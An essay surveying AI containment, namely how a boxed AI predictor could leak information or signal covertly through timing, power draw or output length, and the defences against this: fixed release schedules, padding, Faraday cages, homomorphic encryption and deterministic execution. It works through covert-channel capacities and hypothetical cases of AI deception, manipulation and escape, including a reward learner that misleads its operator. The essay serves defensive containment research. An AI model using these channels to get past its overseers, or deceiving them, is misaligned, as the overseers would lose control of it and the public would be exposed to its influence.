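# Fixing an AI system's timing and resource use so that they reveal nothing beyond its output

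## What an AI's timing, power use and output length can reveal

Researchers have proposed AI systems that would forecast the world without influencing it. Such a predictor takes a question, such as whether a drug will pass its trial, and returns an answer. An outsider can also observe how long the computer takes, how much power it draws, the heat and radio noise it gives off, and the length of the message it sends. A computation's signature is everything an outsider can observe about it apart from the content of its answer. Engineers can hold the signature constant whatever the machine computes, or blur it, so that it reveals little or nothing beyond the answer. The techniques come from computer security, where researchers have worked on the problem since the early 1970s.

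In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a predictor whose training never rewards or penalises it for what happens after someone uses its predictions. Because a published forecast can change the thing it forecasts, they model the released prediction as an intervention on the world, with consequences that the predictor can itself work out. They model only the released prediction this way, not the forty minutes of heavy computation before it.

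Older proposals make the assumption openly. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) studies oracles, which are AIs that act on the world only by answering questions, and assumes they are perfectly boxed in an isolated computer with restricted inputs and outputs. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests asking a predictor about a world in which nobody sees its predictions. People in that world could still notice the machine, because a power meter would register the electricity it uses.

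The omission matters because safety arguments often infer an AI's incentives from a causal diagram. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses a method in which an AI can have an incentive to control a variable only if a directed path runs from its action through that variable to its reward. If the diagram leaves out running time, the analysis will find no incentive to control it, whether or not the real machine has one. Bengio and colleagues' main argument, however, concerns training, and a predictor with no stake in outcomes would have no reason to signal through its running time either. A fixed signature is a safeguard in case that argument fails.

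### Accidental leaks and deliberate signals

A side channel is a path by which a computation unintentionally reveals information through its observable effects, such as timing or power use. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how an eavesdropper can classify the topic of a prompt from the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted packets that carry a chatbot's reply, without decrypting them. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026), the attacker sends the model nothing and runs an unprivileged program on a second graphics processor (GPU) in the same machine. By timing its own work, the program detects when the model is generating text, how long each output is, and whether the model refused the request. The length measurement worked on five models from three families, in a controlled setting where the experimenters fixed each length in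 advance.

Power draw can also reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU. Using five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished AI training, AI inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

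The same physical path can also be a covert channel, which is a path not meant for communication that someone deliberately uses to send a message. *Seeds of SEED* (2021) gives the example of a processor that draws more power awake than asleep. A spy who monitors the power line to learn when the user is playing a game is using a side channel. If the spy also controls what the processor does, the power line is a covert channel. Shmatikov's example in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* uses timing instead. Two virtual machines share a processor, and the first gives up its turn at once to send a 0 or uses the whole turn to send a 1. The second reads the bit by measuring how soon its own turn comes.

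A confined program is a strategic sender if it chooses its timing, power use or output length to convey something or to have some effect. It doesn't need a partner who decodes anything. If readers see a forecast that arrives in two minutes as more confident than one that takes fifty-nine, the delay alone can influence them.

Most security research on signatures assumes an honest program and a hostile outsider. This is reasonable for encryption programs, its usual subject, because the owner wants the key kept secret and the program has no purpose of its own that leaking would serve. To make a system leak data deliberately, an attacker used to need a Trojan horse, a hostile program planted inside it. According to Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, the planted program had to find the sensitive data, encode it and leak it over a long period while a partner program ran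 alongside to receive it, all without setting off alarms. Millen also reports that Bob Morris, asked at a workshop whether anyone malicious had really tried this, answered "Yes."

A confined AI already holds the information and may be able to devise a code for sending it out, so nobody has to plant a program to leak it. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs AI agents, therefore treats the agent as the possible sender. Its list of remaining channels includes the time between the agent's calls to outside services, the length of its outputs, and whether it makes a call at all.

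An encryption routine can leak information unintentionally because some step takes longer for some keys, and its programmer can fix this by rewriting the step. Rewriting doesn't protect against an AI that deliberately sends messages through its timing, because the AI can finish early and then wait for as long as the message requires, so something outside the program has to control the timing.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested deliberate shaping of power use by a GPU's operator, rather than by the program running on it. They tried four ways of disguising training as inference. A classifier trained on other disguises still caught the training at least 99% of the time with three of them. The fourth mixed small, low-compute training updates (a technique called LoRA) into long stretches of decoy inference, and detection fell to between 48% and 88%. It rose to 98% or more when the researchers added a rule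 aimed at the brief dip in power that each update leaves. Across the four disguises, training ran 28% to 69% slower. A motivated party can therefore alter a power signature by accepting slower training, but these disguises had to imitate inference specifically, and a sender who only needs two patterns that a partner can tell apart has a much easier job.

A defence that stops a deliberate sender also stops accidental leaks through the same mechanism. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) points out that a colluding sender makes better use of a mechanism than an unwitting one, so the most a covert channel can carry is an upper limit on what the corresponding side channel can leak. Operating-system researchers rely on this limit. In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) take a Trojan as their opponent for that reason. They leave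 out temperature, power draw, radio emissions and sound because exploiting these generally requires somebody to be near the machine. That exclusion is harder to justify for a boxed AI, because the people who work near the machine may be the people it could want to reach.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The subject started with the deliberate sender. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives private data to a service, a program that someone else owns. The customer wants the program to do its work but be unable to pass the data to its owner. Lampson wanted rules that would hold for any program, including one written to leak.

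Several of Lampson's examples involve files and messages, which a careful operating system can control. Two others involve resource use. In the first, the service encodes data in the amount it charges, and the service's owner receives a copy of the bill. Lampson estimated that restricting the bill's format would reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits"; eliminating it takes stronger measures. In the second, the service varies how much it computes relative to how often it reads the disk, and another program measures the resulting changes in the system's speed. Lampson called only this second kind of path covert. Millen recounts that later writers used the term more broadly.

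Lampson first considered total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program, and rejected it as impractical. The program needs an operating system, which he calls the "supervisor", and even the routine sharing of processor time can carry a signal. So he assumed that the customer trusts the supervisor, and he gave two rules.

The first is masking, which requires the program to let its caller determine everything it feeds into any channel. The customer must even set the bill, which Lampson compared to industrial purchase orders, where the buyer states the price and the vendor may decline. (A refusal that depended on the private data would itself reveal up to one bit.) For a predictor, masking would mean that the operators write down beforehand that each answer will appear on the hour, the machine will draw constant power, and every message will be twelve characters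 long.

The second rule, enforcement, requires the supervisor to ensure that the program's behaviour matches what the caller wrote down. Lampson mentions slowing the program down and generating spurious disk references, and calls enforcement "conceptually straightforward". It is also wasteful, because a supervisor can delay a fast answer but cannot speed up a slow one, so the caller has to choose a time long enough for the slow ones. According to a recollection in *Stories*, from a website about the early operating system Multics, stopping programs from signalling through their demand for the processor would require the scheduler to assign time slots in advance and leave the processor idle when a program did not need its slot.

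Lampson also noted that the supervisor can mask only the channels that somebody has thought of, and he doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. The causal diagram used to analyse incentives has the same limitation.

Because enforcement may be very demanding, he offered a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to bound the capacity of the covert channels, meaning the most information they can carry reliably. Millen describes a simple way to do this, a setting that lengthens every request to the operating system by a chosen number of milliseconds. A long enough delay can make the leak as slow as anyone likes, but it also slows the computer. *AgenticOS* also accepts some leakage. It says it cannot eliminate covert channels, and aims to reduce them to a low rate that can be modeled and monitored.

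### Counting the distinguishable signals

To bound a capacity one needs a way to calculate it, and the most elementary way is to count. Shannon (1949), in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, measured information by a logarithm. If a receiver can reliably tell *M* different signals apart, and each lasts a time *T*, then the channel carries

log₂ *M* bits in time *T*.

A choice between two distinguishable signals carries one bit, a choice among four carries two, and a choice among a thousand carries about ten. A fixed signature is meant to leave only one possible signal, which carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

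The same count applies to a program that holds a secret. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves that the capacity from a program's secret input to its visible output is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. The information an observer gains about the secret cannot exceed their prior uncertainty about the output. That uncertainty is greatest when all *N* outputs are equally likely, where it equals log₂ *N*. The program reaches this limit if the secret fully determines the output and is distributed so that every output is equally likely.

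Counting possible outputs gives a crude bound on the leak, but it errs on the safe side, while an average can understate the risk. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* describes a program that prints its entire secret whenever the secret's last three bits are zero, and otherwise prints 1. For a 128-bit secret, the average leak is only about 16 bits, even though the program reveals the whole secret an eighth of the time. The program has 2¹²⁵ + 1 possible outputs, so counting them gives a bound of about 125 bits. The count also limits what an observer gains, since seeing one of *N* possible outputs can multiply the chance of guessing the secret in one try by at most *N*.

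*M* can be very large on modern hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) considers an AI cluster whose operator may be smuggling data out. Even if a trusted device collects the outgoing traffic and releases it in windows of 10 milliseconds, a 100-gigabit link fits up to about 625,000 small packets into each window. By choosing how many packets to send, the operator can leak log₂ 625,000, or about 19 bits, per window, which is about 1,900 bits a second. The paper describes the order of the packets as a larger channel than their number.

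### A forecaster with a thousand questions

Suppose, as a smaller case that is easier to follow through different countermeasures, that an isolated AI forecaster answers 1,000 questions, one an hour, for about six weeks. It may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", so each answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If it may reply in any second of the hour, and an observer has a clock accurate to the second, the choice of second can carry up to log₂ 3,600, or about 11.8 more bits. When the two choices are independent, the numbers of possible signals multiply, so the bits add.

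| What the observer sees | Distinguishable signals per question | Bits per question, at most | Bits over 1,000 questions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3 | 1.6 | 1,585 |
| Time only, to the second | 3,600 | 11.8 | 11,814 |
| Answer and time | 10,800 | 13.4 | 13,399 |

The timing has over seven times the capacity of the answers. These capacities are upper limits, and a real forecaster would fall short of them, partly because it needs some of the hour to think. If the computation always takes forty minutes, only 1,200 seconds are left to choose from. That rules out two thirds of the possible moments but lowers the limit only from 11.8 bits to 10.2. A more precise clock would have a larger effect, since timing to the millisecond would add about ten bits per question.

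Millen recalls that the Orange Book, the US government's old criteria for secure computers, suggested treating 100 bits a second as a high rate. The forecaster's timing carries about a thirty-thousandth of that. Millen also asked how long a 512-bit encryption key would stay secret at even one bit a second. At its much lower rate, the forecaster could send such a key through its timing in 44 answers, which would take less than two days.

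Sending a message through timing also lets a strategic forecaster keep its answers as accurate as before. To put the message in the answers themselves, it would sometimes have to say "yes" where it believes "no", and later events might expose it.

Output length is different because what it reveals depends on who is looking. Someone who reads the answer learns nothing more from its length. An eavesdropper on an encrypted line sees only that a message is three, two or twelve characters long, and can work out the answer from that unless the operators pad every message to twelve.

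If the operators now fix the whole signature, with answers on the hour, constant power and equal lengths, the 11,814 bits of timing disappear but the 1,585 bits in the answers remain. A "no" can still be false, and a correct "yes" to the question of whether a bank will fail can still start the run that brings the bank down. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed a perfect box and still had this problem to solve, since the AI in it could affect the world through its answers.

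## Design arguments in proposals for boxed AIs and oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed a perfect box. Other researchers have tried to specify a good box, and their designs usually fix some parts of the signature and let the AI choose the rest.

*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) proposes putting an oracle's computer in a bunker and inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. The oracle can choose from only three answers, its operators reset it, and it shuts off when a time limit runs out. The short list of answers limits what the oracle can say, and the cage weakens its radio noise by a measurable amount. Neither affects how much current the machine draws through its supply cable or when it answers.

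### A time limit leaves the timing free

The time limit sets only the latest moment for an answer. If the forecaster with a thousand questions must shut off after an hour, it can still choose any of 3,600 seconds in which to answer, which gives it 11.8 bits per answer. A ten-minute limit leaves 600 seconds, or 9.2 bits, and a one-minute limit leaves 5.9 bits. Because capacity is the logarithm of the number of available moments, halving the limit removes only one bit per answer, while also halving the forecaster's thinking time.

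To close the channel, the operators need a buffer that the forecaster doesn't control. The forecaster can write its answer into the buffer at any time, and the buffer sends the answer on the hour. The operators also have to hide when the forecaster finishes. A machine that goes idle after twenty minutes draws less power for the remaining forty, so anyone who can read the power meter can work out when it finished.

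Sometimes the forecaster will not finish. If the buffer sends nothing, silence becomes a fourth possible signal, and each answer can carry 2 bits instead of 1.6. If the buffer sends "undetermined" instead, there are still only three possible signals.

Resetting an oracle's memory between questions makes it harder for the oracle to spread one message over many answers, because each copy has no record of what earlier copies sent. But every copy runs the same program, so a copy that can infer its place in the sequence from its question (a date might be enough) can work out which piece of the message to send. Resets also don't reduce how much information a single answer can carry.

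### Ranking measures by what they cost

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, a more detailed version of guidelines they published in 2016, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) warn that a contained AI might send messages to its researchers, or to distant third parties, by adjusting its computation to shape its power-usage graphs. They presume there are other such paths that nobody has noticed yet.

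Instead of asking for release, the message might get somebody to do something that seems harmless, such as plugging in a cable. The danger is greater when it reaches people who don't understand what the action does, who may include a building engineer who looks after the electricity supply. Babcock and colleagues propose studying which channels could reach untrained staff and warning people near the machine about actions whose risks are not obvious, but they don't propose a constant power draw.

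They rank countermeasures by cost. Light containment, such as firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes, is cheap and convenient enough for researchers who don't expect to build anything dangerous. Medium containment adds modest costs, within the same order of magnitude as what the project would have spent anyway. Examples include specialised hardware and real-time outside supervision, which the developers test with drills. Heavy containment requires a strong theoretical reason to believe that no AI could get around it. Examples include housing the system in a very inaccessible data centre, encrypting its computation, and limiting its output to a small number of yes/no answers.

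They expect responsible developers to accept medium containment. They think heavy containment would make anyone who used it fall behind in a race. The problem with light containment is that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities discovered in the previous two years, and they see no reason to think any of them would hold a smarter-than-human attacker.

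Their lists don't include a fixed signature, and its category would depend on the job. For the hourly forecaster, a buffer adds some delay and almost no computing, so it would count as light or medium. Keeping the machine at full power for the whole hour, when it computes for only forty minutes, raises the electricity bill by at most half, which is still medium. For an assistant that people talk to all day, making every reply wait as long as the slowest one would be a severe handicap, and developers would probably treat it as heavy.

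Babcock and colleagues describe one of the heavy measures, which they credit to Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011). The AI answers only a few yes/no questions, and a secure shuffle changes the order of the answers before they leave the box. The purpose is to rule out social engineering, meaning manipulation of the staff.

Shuffling an AI's answers reduces the information it can send through their pattern. An AI that answers ten yes/no questions in a known order can choose among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, which is 10 bits. If nobody can undo the shuffle, the answers reveal only the number of yeses. That number has eleven possible values, from zero to ten, so it carries at most 3.5 bits, but the operators can't tell which answer belongs to which question. If they keep a record of the shuffle, they can match answers to questions again, but anyone with the record can also recover the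 AI's pattern. The protection then depends on who has the record. Shuffling also doesn't hide the timing of the answers unless the whole batch is released together at a fixed time.

### Sealing the operator in

A design can also leave some channels open and remove the AI's reason for using them. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a reinforcement learner, meaning that it chooses its actions to maximise a numerical reward. BoMAI works in episodes, and a human operator stays locked in the room with the computer until the episode ends. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, BoMAI first gets zero reward for every remaining step, and then the door opens.

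Cohen and colleagues argue that BoMAI would gain nothing from a plan to crash a market or take over a power station. It maximizes only the reward in its current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of that reward.

The argument for BoMAI still holds if some information leaks. Everyone outside can see when the door opens, and BoMAI can influence that moment by what it tells the operator, so the length of an episode can carry information out. But this signal gets out only after the episode's last reward, so BoMAI has no incentive to send it. A leak during the episode is more serious, because BoMAI would have an incentive to send a message if someone outside could read it from the power meter and act on it in time to change a reward.

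BoMAI also has to *believe* that events outside can't affect its reward, and it starts out knowing nothing about the world. It might come to suppose that its reward is whatever number the computer holds in a certain memory cell. It could then try to trick the operator into leaving the room and starting a process that leads someone to tamper with the cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, every reward so far fits this theory as well as the true one. Cohen and colleagues conclude that "nice" properties of a causal diagram don't establish that an agent in that situation will behave nicely. This also applies to diagrams that leave out running time.

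To fix this, they make BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory. Each model starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory it uses to simulate events within an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. A model of the room alone should need less memory than a model of the room and everything outside it. With a small enough β, BoMAI should therefore settle on models in which the outside world stands still until the door opens. Assuming that harmful models do need more memory, they prove that the probability of BoMAI eventually using only harmless ones approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

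The proof covers only how BoMAI eventually behaves, and the paper offers only informal arguments about its behaviour before then. The paper also calls the algorithm "wildly intractable". The proof requires the room to be sealed. If information leaked through the power line and people outside reacted to it during the episode, an accurate model would have to include those people, and the memory penalty would no longer exclude the models it was meant to exclude.

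The room has to be very secure, and Cohen and colleagues sketch one that they consider affordable for a nation or a large company. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage. The computer sits in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and explosives destroy the whole structure.

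Vibrations are the main concern in this proposal, because something solid has to hold up the glass box. A human body can produce only a limited amount of energy in one episode, which rules out the highest frequencies, and very low frequencies can't carry much information in a limited time, so engineers have to deal with only a finite band. One part of the support would damp vibrations in that band, and another would add enough random noise to mask what remains, so that the operator can send no more than a chosen number of bits. The proposal even discusses neutrinos, although a typical person blocks only one every few years.

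All this limits what the operator can send, but the computer is a stronger source of signals. Critics pointed out that the computer needs electricity and cooling, the operator needs fresh air, and any supply from outside the room could carry information out. Cohen replied that the power supply can go inside the inner concrete wall with the computer, and that the operator could have an oxygen tank and perhaps some ice on the floor. Engineers could also cap the computer's power draw and use that limit to work out how much noise they need to hide its effects.

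This works better for a small computer than for a large one. A single H200, running at its rated 700 watts for forty minutes, gives off about 1.7 megajoules of heat, enough to melt five kilograms of ice. A thousand of them would melt five tonnes per question and would need a sealed power source large enough to run them. However, the walls only have to delay the heat until the operator has left, because after that it can no longer affect the reward.

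The box may not need to be perfect. BoMAI can also raise its reward by persuading the operator, and as long as that is easier, it has little reason to try to get a signal through two vacuums.

Persuasion also limits the design's usefulness. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Cohen's online presentation of the work, Wei Dai objected that BoMAI can only usefully answer questions whose answers the operator can check within the episode. If asked whether certain symptoms require emergency treatment, it would have an incentive to answer "no" even when the truth is "yes", because a "yes" would make the operator leave the room and end the rewards. Cohen accepted that the achievable task is to give an answer that sounds plausible to the operator. This is a serious limitation for forecasting, since an operator in the room cannot check whether a drug will pass its trial.

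Cohen originally planned something closer to a forecaster. The operator would hear the AI's answer, make a prediction on a randomly chosen question before leaving, and reward the AI once the outcome was known. The reward would then arrive after the answer had had time to influence the world, a situation the locked door prevents. To compensate, Cohen wanted the AI to use only models in which its answer does not affect the outcome.

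### Penalising every other effect

Armstrong's essay *Reduced impact AI*, subtitled "no back channels", doesn't rely on containment. In its example, a comet is on course for Earth, and governments have built a laser on the Moon that could vaporise it but lack the data to aim the laser. They ask a superintelligent AI for the coordinates. The AI can move around and is not seriously contained, but it is supposed to supply the coordinates, switch itself off and have no other effect.

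To get this behaviour, Armstrong gives the AI a penalty for leaving traces. A slightly unreliable switch turns it on. Call the event that the switch works *X* and the small chance that it fails ¬*X*. Let *S* be all the information in the world fifty years later, down to the positions and velocities of particles, with a little noise. A far more powerful reasoner could study *S* and ask how much likelier it is if the AI was on than if it was off. A ratio near 1 means that the AI left almost no evidence of itself. Leaving out some background terms, the AI chooses the action *a* that maximises

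E(*U* | *a*) − λ · E( P(*S* | *X*, *O*) / P(*S* | ¬*X*, *O*) | *a* ).

Here *U* measures success at the task, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and *O* is the permitted output. Both probabilities are conditional on *O*, so the comparison is with a world in which the AI stayed off and random noise produced the same message. The AI is not penalised for changes the message causes, however large, but a change caused in any other way raises the ratio and therefore the penalty.

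Armstrong's penalty is attractive for controlling a signature because nobody has to list the channels, whereas Lampson's supervisor must. The penalty covers heat, radio noise and any other path that leaves evidence behind, including one that only the AI knows about. But it works only if the AI actually has Armstrong's goal and estimates the penalty well, and anyone who could reliably give an AI that goal would have much less need of a box. A cage or a buffer works the same way whatever the AI's goals are, which is why people want one when they aren't sure of the goals.

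Armstrong suggests that *O* could be the output of a particular wire. If that includes the time at which the signal arrives, the timing is exempt from the penalty and the forecaster keeps its 11.8 bits per answer. To remove them, the designers would have to define *O* as the text alone.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, turn the idea into several formal penalties. In one of them, designers choose billions of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI pays a penalty equal to

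*R* = max |P(*V* | *X*, *O*) − P(*V* | ¬*X*, *O*)|,

where *V* is a full set of values for those facts and the maximum runs over all possible sets. An AI that gained real power would disturb some of these facts, whatever it was trying to do.

They note that the AI's own electricity consumption can't be one of the facts, because it differs between "on" and "off" regardless of the AI's behavior. The consumption of the whole county could be, if the AI's share disappears in the noise. Someone reading the AI's power meter could therefore still tell whether it was on. They recommend a box to keep people from seeing this, which is an unusual use for one. A fixed signature would serve the same purpose. If the machine drew the same power whether or not the switch had worked, the meter wouldn't show whether the AI was on, and any visible effect would have to come from the AI's decisions.

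Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that exempting the message from the penalty does not make the message safe, and that the penalty's weight is hard to set. At a high weight the AI does nothing, and someone who gradually lowers the weight might go straight from an AI that does nothing to a dangerous one, with no useful setting in between. They also think that an AI able to modify itself might change this kind of goal, which depends on the AI's own probability estimates.

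A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* pointed out another loophole, in which the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. Armstrong replied that the AI would also have to deal with the light that had already left the solar system. The designers could make this even harder by requiring *S* to cover several years instead of a single moment.

### Running the AI under encryption

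Christiano, in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), begins with the problem of signatures. Any computer gives off heat and radiation, and it is hard to say what a superintelligence could do with them. Christiano's answer uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it and produces a result that is itself encrypted. The box works like this:

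1. The operators make a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the secret key can decrypt it.
2. They encrypt the AI's program and all the data it will need, and load them onto the host computer. The secret key stays somewhere else.
3. The host runs the AI in encrypted form. It never learns what the AI is computing.
4. After a set time, the host stops the AI. It then runs an automatic checker on the AI's answer, also under encryption, and the checker produces one encrypted bit, "pass" or "fail".
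5. Whoever has the secret key decrypts that bit. After a "fail" they decrypt nothing else. After a "pass" they decrypt the approved output and nothing more.

An ordinary computer uses its data to decide which branch of a program to run and when to stop. A host that can't read the data can't do this, so it has to run a fixed circuit, a list of additions and multiplications set in advance. The circuit computes both branches wherever the original program would choose between them, selects one result under encryption, and continues to the end even if the program would have stopped early. One reader worried that an AI might encode a threat in its pattern of branches, but a fixed circuit performs the same operations every time.

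The encrypted numbers depend on what the AI is thinking, and a chip's power draw can vary slightly with the numbers it handles. But anyone without the key who could use those variations to distinguish the AI from a harmless program of the same size would have broken the encryption. So although the power draw isn't strictly constant, no feasible calculation can extract anything about the AI from it.

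This guarantee is stronger than any cage provides, but the scheme that Christiano relied on is secure only if a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is too hard for the AI to solve. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (Terrisse, 2023) proposes a different kind of homomorphic encryption that avoids such assumptions but works only on quantum computers.

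The decryption key is another weak point. Christiano notes that a computer using the key would leak some of it as radiation, which a powerful enough AI might recover, so the decryption has to happen well away from the host. Whoever holds the key could also decrypt a rejected answer out of curiosity. To prevent this, Christiano hoped that cryptographers would find a way to destroy the original key and leave a restricted one that decrypts only approved outputs. Until then, the operators have to trust the key holder to decrypt the verdict first and to stop if it is a "fail".

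The AI can still convey information through its approved output, and how much it can convey depends on the question. If a problem has only one correct answer and the checker can recognise it, the AI can only give that answer or fail. If there are many correct answers, the AI can influence people by choosing among them. Christiano originally wanted the AI to design a second, provably friendly AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that anyone who could check such a design would need help producing it, and Christiano agreed that the check was the weak part of the plan.

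The checker can confirm that the forecaster wrote "yes", "no" or "undetermined", but not that the answer is honest, because nobody can verify a forecast in advance. Encryption would therefore remove the 11.8 bits of timing information per question but leave the 1.6 bits in the answer. A buffer and a constant power draw aim at the same result with much less computing, but encryption would also protect against channels that nobody has thought of.

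*FHE can't save us*, a 2024 essay, estimates that fully homomorphic encryption takes between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times as much computing as ordinary computation. At the low end, a forecast that ordinarily takes forty minutes would take four weeks, and answering the thousand questions one after another would take 76 years. At the high end, a single forecast would take 76 years.

Special chips would only partly reduce the slowdown. *The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI*, a version of the same essay under another title, explains that encrypted computation is slow mainly because it requires far more operations, not because ordinary processors are bad at the work. Early supporters had hoped for something like a tenfold slowdown on twenty times as many processors. *FHE can't save us* predicts that the overhead will remain prohibitive for the foreseeable future. It also warns that a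 working cryptographic box would be dangerous because it would concentrate power.

### Keeping information from getting in

Christiano's box keeps the outside world from learning what happens inside. David Dalrymple (davidad) argues in *Side-channels* (2022) that it is much easier to keep a program inside from learning about the outside world. Someone outside a computer can use microphones, magnetic sensors or an accurate clock to find out what it is doing, and no shielding stops everything. Dalrymple notes that "timing information still propagates as far away as outputs do". A program inside the computer has no such instruments, only its inputs and its own calculations.

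The argument requires deterministic execution, meaning that the same program with the same inputs always produces the same result. The operators remove the program's access to clocks, networks and random numbers, and use error-correcting memory. If the machine then computes correctly, the result would be the same on any other correct machine, so it can't depend on the room temperature, the time of day or who is watching. The program therefore can't learn about these things.

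The inputs matter just as much. Davidad claims that an AI can be unable to learn, say, human psychology if its training data would look the same in a universe with quite different inhabitants. Games of Go that an AI plays against itself meet this condition, but text from the internet does not, nor would the data a forecaster needs to predict drug trials or bank failures.

Deterministic execution doesn't close the timing channel, even for a program without a clock. The forecaster can still slow itself down with pointless calculations and count its own steps to control by how much. But it can't measure the actual delay or detect whether anyone noticed, so it has to choose a code without knowing whether it will work.

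Several readers doubted that real hardware is deterministic enough. One pointed out that computers round off decimal numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. If eight processor cores each add up an eighth of a list, the rounding errors reveal that arrangement, and several such clues might let an AI guess what kind of machine it is running on. Davidad thought that most of these details would be natural choices for any computer designer anywhere, so they would reveal little about our world. The reader answered that each small design choice still adds a few bits of information.

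Another objection was that cosmic rays and heat sometimes flip bits in memory, and a program can notice these faults. Davidad cited error rates of 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours, and estimated that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took 1 to 3 million device-hours. That implies between 0.0002 and 0.06 faults during training, so the AI would most likely see none. Even a run a hundred times longer would have six at most, and random bit flips contain almost no useful information about the world.

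Faults that a program causes on purpose are harder to dismiss. Writing to the same place in memory very rapidly can flip nearby bits, an effect known as rowhammer that depends on how fast the writes come. A reader suggested that a program could insert another instruction between the writes and count how many rounds it takes to flip a bit, which would reveal how long the instruction took. The program could use this as a clock to exploit the same kind of processor flaw as Spectre, an attack in which a confined program uses small differences in timing to infer data it isn't allowed to read. The reader wasn't sure this would work, but davidad's error rates don't rule it out, because they describe accidental faults.

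Davidad's best evidence is that deterministic execution already exists in smart contracts, blockchain programs that have to produce identical results on every computer in a network. Engineers have adapted general-purpose software to guarantee this. Davidad believes an AI laboratory could do the same on GPUs with no noticeable loss of speed, although standard sandboxing products wouldn't be enough. If that is right, the setup would count as medium containment at most.

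A forecaster, however, would get much of the missing feedback from its operators. Suppose it delays an answer on Monday to alarm somebody about a bank. If Tuesday's question is whether that bank will survive the week, the forecaster has reason to think the signal got through.

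## Proofs about fixed schedules and padding

A buffer that releases every answer on the hour stops a forecaster from signalling through the timing of its answers. The proof is short because it requires only counting what an observer could see, with no assumptions about the forecaster's goals.

### One release time and one length

Suppose the buffer sends one twelve-character message at the end of every hour, and sends "undetermined" if the forecaster has not finished. The release time and the length then have only one possible value each, so they carry zero bits, and only the 1,585 bits in the answers remain. If the forecaster misses a deadline on purpose, the buffer sends "undetermined", which the forecaster could have written anyway.

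If a missed deadline looks different from an ordinary "undetermined", for example because the buffer sends nothing, it acts as a fourth signal and raises the limit over 1,000 answers to 2,000 bits. The leak is much larger if the buffer waits up to another hour and sends a late answer as soon as it is ready. The forecaster can then answer at the deadline or in any of the 3,600 seconds after it, and the choice among those 3,601 times can carry 11.8 bits per answer, as much as if there were no buffer. Operators can also recreate the fourth signal by accident if they log which "undetermined" answers came from timeouts and let staff read the log.

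The buffer needs its own hardware too. If it shares a processor with the forecaster, the forecaster may be able to delay a release slightly by keeping the processor busy. If an observer could tell eight different delays apart, the timing would carry 3 bits per answer, nearly twice as much as the answer itself.

With a single release time, every question takes as long as the slowest one allowed. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, prove a general version of this for language-model services. These services store the work they have done on the opening of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt opens the same way. The second reply then arrives sooner, which reveals that somebody has already used that opening. Hiding this requires fast and slow replies to have the same distribution of release times. Sun and Xiao show that this shared distribution must be at least as late as both original ones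 at every percentile, because a reply can't be released before it has been computed.

Suppose that 900 of the forecaster's questions need five minutes each and the other 100 need fifty. The operators ask each question as soon as they have the previous answer. Without a buffer, the work takes about 158 hours. With one-hour slots, it takes 1,000 hours. Six-minute slots would cut that to 100 hours, but all the fifty-minute questions would come back "undetermined".

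### Bucketing

Lampson suggested bounding a channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative to closing it, and bucketing is a simple way to do that. The operators permit a few release times instead of one, and hold each answer until the next one. With releases at 7.5, 15, 30 and 60 minutes, the easy questions take 7.5 minutes, the hard ones take 60, and the whole job takes about 213 hours. An observer sees one of four durations, so the timing reveals at most 2 bits per answer.

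The total leak over many answers depends on whether the order of their durations carries information. *A Provably Secure and Efficient Countermeasure against Timing Attacks* (Köpf and Dürmuth, 2009) proposed bucketing for encryption programs that also use blinding. Blinding scrambles each incoming message with a fresh random number before the program works on it and removes the effect afterwards. The running time then depends on the secret key and the random number, but not on anything an attacker chose. Each run is an independent draw from the same distribution, so the order of the durations carries no information about the key, and an attacker can learn only from how often each duration occurred.

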